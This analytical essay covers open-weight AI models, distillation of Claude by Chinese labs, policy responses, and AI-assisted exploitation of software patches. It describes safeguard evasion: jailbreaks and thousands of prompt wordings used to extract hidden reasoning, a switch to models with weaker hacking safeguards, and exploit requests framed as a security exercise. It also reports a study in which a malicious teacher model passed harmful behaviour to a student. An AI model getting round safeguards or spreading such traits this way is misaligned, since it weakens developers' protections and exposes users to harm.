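In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and Moonshot's K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the accusation and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

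Xian was right that Fable can't explain most of K3. But the reply understates how long Fable was available, since Fable first went on sale on 9 June, before export controls interrupted access. More importantly, the reply leaves out older Claude models. Anthropic says in its September report that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes was by Zhipu. Anthropic's own evidence therefore gives little support to the claim about Fable, but a good deal to the wider claim that Moonshot distilled Claude.

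Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese government has given two different answers. In July it insisted that China's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September its commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, but defended distillation as a common way for models to learn from one another and said American companies use it too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports this second answer and adds that in July the ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models.

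Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in their progress, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert similarly thinks the leading Chinese laboratories don't depend on distillation. But Anthropic says their progress depends on American models "in significant part". It has an interest in saying so, because it supports export controls on chips and wants to explain why Chinese models have improved despite them.

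The companies' behaviour suggests that they find distillation useful. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to harvest the conversations. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Access is cheap, though, so the benefit needn't be large to justify this effort. I think distillation is a real help to nearly all of these companies, but I wouldn't call it the core of what they do.

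### Safeguards that stay behind

A student model learns only what its training text contains. If a distiller asks Claude a million programming questions, it gets a million programs and hardly any refusals, so the student sees few examples of refusal. The distiller can also delete the refusals it does get. Some of a closed model's protections, such as account bans and separate programs that screen requests, aren't part of the model and stay with the developer.

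Anthropic says its own experiments show that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contain little about either. Its explanation is that general reasoning ability carries over to nearly every task. This is plausible, but better reasoning would help the student model less if its original training data left out the relevant material, which is presumably why Moonshot removed hacking material before releasing K3.1 Pro.

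The student's developer can still add its own safeguards. It could even distil Claude's refusals by asking Claude harmful questions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar when it had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy censors, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

### Traits that pass unnoticed

Some traits can pass to a student model through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

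They repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made malicious, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about a tenth of the innocent questions it was asked, while the original model gave none.

The effect largely depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Call the shared starting weights *θ* and the teacher's weights *θ + εΔ*, where *Δ* is the direction in which the teacher has moved and *ε* is small. Let *J* describe how a change in the weights changes the outputs on the training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *εJΔ*. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *JᵀJΔ*. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by *Δ*:

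*ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0*

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about, and will usually move it closer. The preference for owls transfers along with everything else. If the two models start from unrelated weights, there is no shared *Δ* and the argument fails. When Cloud and colleagues tried models from different families, the trait generally didn't transfer.

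Later tests suggest that the effect is also easy to disrupt. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too.

Hidden traits of Claude are therefore unlikely to reach Kimi in this way, because the two models started from different weights. The risk is greater among the thousands of altered versions of one open model, which share starting weights and may be trained on each other's outputs. Visible habits, however, can pass between any two models. If Claude flatters people in its answers, a student trained on those answers will learn to flatter too.

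### Hiding, altering, checking and withholding

Closed developers have four main defences, and each has a cost for honest customers.

Developers can hide a model's reasoning. Claude now gives customers a summary of it, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Hiding the reasoning also makes answers harder to check, because a doctor or an engineer who wants to know how the model reached its conclusion sees only the summary. Some distillers have obtained the full reasoning anyway. One laboratory made more than 12,000 requests to see which wordings worked. The vast majority failed, but the few that succeeded were enough to start a larger campaign.

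A developer can alter its model's outputs to make them less useful as training data. This can protect how the model reaches an answer, but the answer itself is harder to protect. A correct program, for example, is useful training data, and changes that make it less useful to a competitor will probably make it less useful to a customer too. The developer could give worse answers only to suspected distillers, but if it does so secretly, researchers it wrongly suspects may unknowingly publish wrong results. Anthropic withdrew a policy of this kind in 2026 after researchers complained.

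Developers can check who is using their models, but this is difficult because distillers spread their requests over many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which a busy coding agent could also reach. Moonshot's relayed requests came to fewer than six per account per day, too few for any per-account limit to catch. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, traces them to an organisation, and asks users it suspects to prove their identity.

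Even accurate checks would mostly flag honest accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 25,000 of them belong to distillers. If its checks catch 90% of the distiller accounts and wrongly flag one honest account in 200, they would flag 22,500 distiller accounts and about 50,000 honest ones.

The checks also have to work against a large grey market. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes sellers who offer Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists access to American models, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. The sellers supply accounts, foreign phone numbers and false documents. If a service requires a real person to appear, some sellers travel to poor countries to recruit one. They keep prices down partly by selling records of their customers' conversations to model developers. A developer that buys those records doesn't have to use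 Claude itself, so it has no account to ban. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban, and Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to fully restrict distillation when access is so scattered.

A narrower defence, which protects a single ability, has had some success. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. So a developer can make one ability hard to copy, though this means refusing some legitimate security researchers. Unless other developers do the same, the distiller can use their models instead.

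The last defence is to withhold the model from most customers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. This is the surest defence, but it is also the most expensive because the developer loses sales, and everyone else goes without the model. Lambert says Anthropic could restrict its latest models to its own products, but he expects no leading laboratory to stop selling other companies access to its models for use in their software any time soon.

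### Models that outsiders could never query

Withheld models also provide a test of how much distillation matters. If open models match a closed model about as quickly as usual, even though their developers couldn't query it, distillation can't be the main reason they keep up. If they take much longer, it probably is.

Mythos Preview is the closest thing to such a test so far. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and never sold it to the public, but Ruberry reports that by September the company was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. On the face of it, Zhipu caught up within about five months without a teacher model.

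But Zhipu did use another model as a teacher, giving hacking puzzles to that other American company's leading model and collecting the solutions, some of which Opus 4.6 graded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had improved at hacking about as much as Mythos Preview that April, so withholding Mythos didn't make that ability unavailable. The case shows that an open developer can match a particular model it has never queried, but not that it could have done so if every model of that standard had been withheld.

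DeepSeek's R1 is an older case with a similar flaw. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers, but DeepSeek matched several of o1's scores in 130 days. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of having extracted the reasoning, and even if it hadn't, customers could buy o1's answers throughout that time.

A fair test would require every leading developer to withhold the same ability for longer than the usual lag, with no leaks and no resold conversations. If distillation triples the value of a follower's compute, open models with that ability should then arrive about five to ten months later than usual. If they arrived on time, they would not have needed to copy the ability, though what they had already learned from weaker closed models might still have helped.

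## Who will keep paying for open models, and who will permit them

Followers can copy closed models only while somebody pays to develop them. They also need money to train their own models, and their governments have to let them publish the results. So far they have had both money and permission, but each depends on decisions by a fairly small number of companies and officials.

### What a lead has to earn

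Suppose a closed developer spends *F* on a new model. As long as the model is better than anything people can download, it brings in a profit of *π* a month, before subtracting *F*. When an equally good open model appears, every customer switches and the profit stops. If the lead lasts *L* months, the developer recovers its costs only if

*πL ≥ F*

Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $5 billion and earns $1 billion a month while it stays ahead. The developer then needs a five-month lead to break even. It would lose $2 billion with a three-month lead and $1 billion with a four-month lead, which is Epoch AI's average lag. With the lead of about nine months that private tests suggest, it would make about $4 billion.

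In practice customers don't all leave at once. Suppose the developer keeps a share *s* of its monthly profit after the lead ends, and retires the model *T* months after release. The condition becomes

*πL + sπ(T − L) ≥ F*

With a three-month lead and a model that stays on sale for a year, the developer breaks even if it keeps about 22% of its monthly profit during the other nine months. Some customers will stay because they trust the brand, want support or have organised their work around the developer's tools. Their use also gives the developer data for improving its next model. Falling running costs also help. If the model brings in $2 billion a month and costs $1 billion a month to run, halving the running cost raises the monthly profit to $1.5 billion, so a three-month lead earns $4.5 billion.

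Both formulas treat each model as a separate project, but a developer stays ahead if it always has a newer model ready by the time followers match its last one. If followers are three months behind and the leader releases a new model every three months, its newest model is always ahead. On the invented figures, the leader then earns $1 billion every month and at least breaks even if each model costs no more than $3 billion. Over several years, the leader profits if being ahead earns more per month than staying ahead costs.

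### Why followers need a leader

Dean Ball, who supports open models and works at OpenAI, calls them "inherently decelerationist" in a post that Interconnects discusses. Interconnects agrees about the economics, because strong open models lower closed laboratories' profit margins, which leaves the laboratories less to reinvest, and investors who expect lower profits will also put in less. It doesn't think this will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies, and it welcomes a slower pace because people get more time to deal with new capabilities.

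If the effect were much stronger, the followers would suffer as well. Interconnects points out that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next big advance. Suppose it costs $1 billion to match a model that cost the leader $5 billion. If the leader's profits fall so far that it stops, the followers lose a model to learn from, and one of them has to pay the full $5 billion for the next advance. As a group they would do better to leave the leader some profit. But, as with fishing fleets that share a fishery, no follower has a reason to hold back alone, because another would take the customers.

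If the leader cuts its spending, the effect depends on how much the followers rely on it. If they slow down equally, the lag stays the same and everybody progresses more slowly. If they keep their old pace, the lead shrinks, the leader earns less and it has to cut again. The first outcome seems more likely, since followers learn so much from the leader's products and methods. Some companies can also fund frontier models with money from their other businesses. Google and Meta have enormous cash flows, and in July 2026 Interconnects ranked both behind Moonshot. Thin profits might therefore change which company leads before they stop progress at the frontier.

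### Who pays the followers

Companies that publish weights find it harder to recover their costs, because anyone can run the model without paying them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. The committees said that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

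Suppose a developer spends $500 million to catch up and then earns $20 million a month from subscriptions and licence fees. It would need 25 months to recover the money, but a better open model would probably arrive within three, so somebody else would have to cover the shortfall.

In China, part of that money comes from the state. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says the leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and are supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Private investors contribute too. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

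That investment counts against Interconnects' mid-2026 prediction that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have trouble raising money first, possibly before the end of the year. But Interconnects also expected the trouble to take three to nine months to affect their models. If the money ran out in December 2026, the effect would become noticeable between March and September 2027, so the strong releases of late 2026 are poor evidence that the funding is secure.

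Smaller developers are in more danger than DeepSeek. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) says the market for open models is so crowded that only the most successful models get any adoption. He expects many small and medium-sized developers to move into a niche or find another way to make money. That would leave fewer suppliers, though those left could still be very good.

A developer can release a model's weights and still sell access to it as a service. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high in July that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. But a company short of chips can't serve all the customers it attracts, and once the weights are public, other hosts can serve those customers and keep the income. RedMonk found a gap of 10 to 14 days between a Chinese model's launch and the release of its weights, which gives the developer only a short time without such competition.

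Interconnects also predicts new ways of funding open models, as governments and companies realise that depending on a single supplier is risky. Ten governments contributing $50 million each could pay for one model at the hypothetical price of $500 million, but repeating this every few months to keep up would be a large commitment.

### Why companies give weights away

Interconnects, which has followed the Chinese laboratories for years, argues that they originally published weights because they needed people to try their models, talk about them and report problems, especially around San Francisco. An American company may refuse to send customer data to a server in China, but it can run Chinese weights on an American server, as Airbnb does. A little-known developer therefore gains much more from publishing weights than OpenAI would.

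Other companies publish models because they sell something that people use with them. Free models increase sales of chips and cloud services, just as cheaper cars increase sales of petrol. This explains why Nvidia publishes Nemotron and why Amazon, which rents out computers, published Ergo. It also explains many of the signatures on the July open letter.

A company that is behind can hurt the leader by publishing a model, which forces the leader to lower its prices. The company gives up little income, because few people would have paid for the second-best closed model. This motive disappears if the company takes the lead.

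Governments have their own reasons to support open models. The House Homeland Security Committee says China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap exports with products that customers find hard to leave. Interconnects compares this to China's approach to cars and solar panels, where companies won customers worldwide first and planned to profit later. Lambert expects wealthy countries without a leading laboratory to turn to open models too, because these are probably their only realistic way to start an AI industry of their own.

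The committee's account and Interconnects' are compatible. Companies could have begun publishing to get noticed, and the state could have adopted the practice once it saw the benefits. The committee is right that replacing a model can take months, but it probably overestimates how dependent users become. It compares open models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. A network operator needs its supplier for spare parts and updates, but Airbnb can keep running the Qwen weights it already has, whatever Alibaba does, and can choose another company's model next time. Lambert notes that many users install an open model once and never replace it, so they never pay for an upgrade either.

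Most of these motives are strongest for companies that are behind. A company with the best model doesn't need to give away its weights to get attention, and has the most to lose by publishing them. The exceptions are companies such as Nvidia, which would profit from a free frontier model as long as people needed its chips to run it. Open models will probably keep trailing closed ones even if their developers solve every technical problem, because a developer that catches up will be tempted to stop publishing its weights.

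### Releases and retreats in late 2026

The record of late 2026 is mixed.

| Company | Published | Kept closed or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, within two weeks of its October launch | |
| Mistral | Large 4, with a trillion weights, in October | |
| Amazon | Ergo, in December | |
| Alibaba | Earlier Qwen models | Qwen4-Max, launched in November without weights |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Muse Spark, at its launch in April |
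| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Its weights, apparently for about two months |

In July Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, would be open, and Interconnects took this as a sign that Chinese companies were becoming even more committed to publishing their models. Four months later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model, as Bloomberg reported. This may not be a change of policy. Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed, so the July announcement was the exception, and the company could still publish Qwen4-Max later.

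The delay at Z.ai is also hard to interpret. The company launched GLM-5.3 in August, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) still treated the release of the weights as news on 22 October. Z.ai could have waited because the model is good at hacking, or because waiting gave it two months of sales without competition from other hosts.

The releases came from companies in China, France and the United States with quite different sources of income, so one bankruptcy or one new law would not end the supply of open models. Mistral's release, reported by The Next Web, matters here mainly because neither Washington nor Beijing governs the company.

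Quality is less evenly spread. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo trailed the best public closed model by about six months in December 2026, while Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed it by about three. If all Chinese developers had stopped publishing then, the lag would have doubled, but strong open models would still have existed. The lag could grow further over time, because American developers also build on Chinese models and research.

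### Washington's memorandum on distillation

The White House has concentrated on distillation. On 23 April 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, which says that foreign entities, mainly in China, are running industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models. They allegedly use jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and large numbers of proxy accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the memorandum as part of an emerging American response to distillation by Chinese companies.

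The memorandum doesn't name any companies (Defense One, 2026), and it doesn't impose any penalties itself. In it, the White House promises to share intelligence with American AI companies and to explore ways of holding the distillers accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Shared intelligence could be quite useful, since a campaign spread over several American services may look harmless to each of them.

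The day before Kratsios signed the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would go further. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Sanctions might deter a company that needs foreign investors or customers, but would be less effective against the small resellers who supply many of the accounts.

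Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has proposed lawful distillation by American companies. The idea is attractive because closed developers usually forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, which puts an American company that obeys these terms at a disadvantage against a foreign one that ignores them. If distillation helps a follower as much as having several times the compute, as Ho estimates, the disadvantage could be large.

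The effect on the leader depends on whether it gets paid. If the government overrode the developers' terms, more followers would catch up sooner and the leader would earn less. If followers bought a licence instead, they would help pay for the models they learn from. In the first invented example, a leader with a three-month lead was $2 billion short, which eight licences at $250 million each would cover. Chinese companies could still use fake accounts and pay nothing, and leaders might refuse to sell a licence to a serious competitor at any price.

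### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Officials have also considered restricting the models themselves. Interconnects quotes a July 2026 Axios report listing several options. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies on it. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered a public warning, and the White House had considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says the aim is to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them outright.

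By November the administration was discussing a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, says that companies such as Airbnb might have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

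The two House committees want more. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" showing which models a product contains. They also want an American open-weight initiative, and concede that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers want.

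Other politicians want to support American open models. A bill to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November two senior House Republicans asked President Trump to back cheap American models, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported.

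The administration has treated American open models leniently. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in August that a White House framework for testing advanced models before release left them out. Under the framework, developers would voluntarily submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Testing before release matters more for the safety of open models, because a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. The exemption did little harm as long as the best American open models were well behind the best closed ones. People familiar with the framework said that an open model with a breakthrough in capability might need testing later.

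American policy thus mixes two separate worries. One is that a Chinese developer might build hidden behaviour into a model, or gain influence over the companies that depend on it. Keeping Chinese models out of power stations and government contracts is a sensible response to this. The other is that criminals and hostile states will misuse open models. Restrictions on American companies do very little to prevent that, because a ransomware gang won't obey them.

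Interconnects argues that a ban would make the second problem worse in the short term. The best American closed models refuse many hacking tasks, so if American companies couldn't use Chinese open models either, attackers abroad could probe American networks with tools that many American defenders lacked. This is a good argument against a broad ban, but closed developers can reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

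It also argues that bans can't work, because training a model near the frontier costs much less than serving one to huge numbers of customers. If the United States banned open models trained with more than some amount of compute, another country would eventually train and publish one. That is probably true, but a ban could still cause a useful delay. Interconnects says that open models are close behind whether the lag is three, six or nine months, but six extra months could matter a lot to a hospital that needs to replace old software.

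### Beijing's switch

China's government could do far more than Washington to stop the release of the best open models, because the companies that publish them are in China. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported in July that the commerce ministry had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also talked about treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence.

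Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered version of such limits at a roundtable in May. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced ones would require a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models inside China or not release them at all.

Later in July, President Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI at the World AI Conference. Interconnects infers that the government sees little danger in current open models and would act if it measured a serious risk. This is plausible, but Beijing is worried about stronger models. Potkin's sources said Chinese officials feared that Washington might use Mythos against China. An open Chinese model as strong as Mythos could help criminals attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones.

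On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The list would not cover anything that developers have already open-sourced or described in academic papers. Until the government adopts a final version, companies have to register before they export any of the 23 technologies.

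The draft is fairly favourable to open models. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get automatic licences and could generally export as soon as they had reported it. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October. The new rules also didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

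Three features of the draft could still make it harder to publish models:

- It would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can do both, and nothing in the ministry's published answers settles how the rules would treat one.
- It would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data".
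- It leaves out access through apps, websites and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company that sells a service abroad avoids the paperwork, while one that publishes weights has to register.

Companies must state on the registration form who will receive the technology and in which country, which is hard to answer when anyone will be able to download the model. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants more oversight of technology that leaves the country, not an end to its companies' business abroad. For now, the rules give the government advance notice of a release and let it refuse one later.

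### What had been decided by December 2026

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| White House memorandum on distillation | Issued in April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee in April |
| Entity List action over distillation | None by mid-October |
| Ban on American companies using Chinese models | Discussed but not adopted |
| Compulsory disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
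| The House committees' 12 recommendations | Published in November, not binding |
| Chinese registration before export | Required since 16 October |
| Chinese export list | Draft, open for comment until 15 November |

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation in mid-October. Five weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over distillation. Both governments had discussed controls much more than they had imposed them.

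The American and Chinese governments permit open models partly out of self-interest. American businesses like cheap models. Even a US government website used one from Alibaba to search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models. Either government could change its mind quickly after a serious attack with an open model.

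### Which controls could work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department's June order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had an immediate effect because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone. The same order would have been useless for Kimi K3, because Moonshot can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

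Control over chips takes effect earliest, because a developer without enough good chips can't train its next model. It also can't serve many customers with its current one. American export controls have probably helped to keep the leading closed laboratories ahead, though Chinese companies have partly got around them. Once weights are public, the controls can only limit how many copies a Chinese user can run.

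The Entity List controls exports such as chips, but it is much less useful for keeping models out. Z.ai is already on the list, and US government testers at CAISI could still download its model GLM-5.2. A source had told Axios that listing a Chinese laboratory would effectively cut off American access to its technology.

Hosts are easier to regulate. Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips, so most people who want to use it have to rent access from a host. If Washington ordered American cloud companies to stop hosting K3, a large share of its American users would lose access almost immediately, and some of them would move to a foreign host. The order would also become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a single gaming card will match today's best models in 6 to 12 months. People could then run models of that quality without a host.

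A government can also control which models large companies use, because these companies employ lawyers, sign contracts and have a lot to lose. The main difficulty is finding the models. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says it substantially retrained Qwen before using it. An altered model can pass through several products under different names. A bill of materials would help honest companies keep track, but officials would struggle to prove that a company had left something out. The Chinese developer also might not lose any money. Alibaba would lose a well-known user but no payment if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

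The most powerful way for governments to control open models is to stop companies from publishing them. Perhaps a dozen companies can train strong open models, and their governments can easily identify them. China could stop Moonshot and Z.ai, and the United States could try to stop Amazon and Nvidia, though the companies would probably challenge the order in court. Neither government could stop Mistral without help from France or the European Union. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they are still far from agreeing on what companies may publish.

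No government can recover the copies people have already downloaded, and the House Homeland Security Committee says removing a copy's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in compute.

Stopping new releases would still make a big difference. If every major developer stopped publishing weights in January 2027 and closed models kept doubling in effective compute every six months, the best closed models would be about 16 months ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro by January 2028, with about six times its effective compute. Open models would be much less of a counterweight to the leading laboratories. But Kimi would be just as useful to a criminal attacking an old, unpatched system as on the day Moonshot published it.

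## Whether defenders can keep up

An old model threatens a computer system only while the system has flaws the model can exploit. Whether the harms from open models stay tolerable therefore depends largely on how fast defenders can find weaknesses, fix them and get the fixes to everyone who needs them. Open models trail closed ones by a few months. Defenders can fix a web browser in days, but securing a hospital's computers or getting a new vaccine to people can take much longer than those few months.

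### When both sides put in more effort

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that it can shift even when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half a border, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, probably in part because of cost, and Germany invaded that way in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

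They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, defenders find *D*, and defenders fix everything they find. The number of flaws that attackers can still use is, on average,

*S = A × (1 − D/N)*

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
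| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, they mostly find different ones at first, so attackers benefit. Later, defenders find nearly all the flaws and attackers have few left to use. Better AI has the same effect as extra effort because it lets both sides find more flaws in the same time. It could therefore make software less safe for a while and much safer afterwards.

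It is hard to tell which row describes today's software, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. Before similar models became widely available, defenders using Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, so earlier defenders had missed a great deal. There are also signs that AI can search for flaws more thoroughly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that AI analysis covered the barrier between a hostile web page and the rest of the computer much better than fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Mozilla's engineers had struggled to find flaws in the barrier that way.

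The formula assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the extreme case where both find exactly the same 50, attackers have none left. This is an underrated argument for open weights, since a defender can run the same model that an attacker will use. But the formula also assumes that no new flaws appear, and programmers (and their AI agents) add new ones every day.

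*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including the likelihood of war, the amount of damage and the difficulty of an attack. It suggests that finding ways to help defenders matters more than working out which side is ahead. That is good advice for a government choosing what to fund, but judging whether the harms will stay bounded still requires some estimate of the damage.

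### A fix that nobody has installed

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw disappears as soon as a defender finds it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical study of how attackers and defenders compete over flaws, treats finding and patching as separate bottlenecks. In one of its scenarios, patching becomes fast enough, but attackers multiply faster than defenders can find flaws. Defenders can also find flaws fast enough but patch them too slowly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a patch protects people only after somebody has checked it, rolled it out and persuaded them to install it.

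A published fix can even help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. The time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it is called the patch gap. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, the model built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Each of the Windows attacks let an attacker with a limited account take full control of the machine.

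All eight Windows attacks were ready within 18 hours, SecurityWeek reports. An update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's Windows computers, and they don't restart to finish installing it until day 11 if their users keep putting it off. There are good reasons for the delay. Technicians often have to test a fix to make sure it won't crash anything, and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched.

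Criminals can also be fast. Digital Today cites a Google report that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed. Attackers exploited a flaw in another tool, Marimo, in less than ten hours. Skilled people could have done this without AI, so the two cases are better evidence of how little time defenders have than of what AI has changed.

### Six Firefox releases

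In an October 2026 Epoch AI study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether an open model could exploit the patch gap by itself. They played the part of an unsophisticated hacker. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

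The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each attack cost about $1,000 in compute. The researchers had presented the requests as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked them.

The $1,000 doesn't include the cost of getting started. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic practice environment. A criminal might need less now that the study has shown the attack is possible, but probably more than $1,000 for the first success. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the next attack should be harder.

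GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, even after the researchers spent about another $100,000. They warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed, and they make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. The study gives strong evidence about one popular browser over six weeks, and the failure against Chrome shows that careful engineering still helps defenders.

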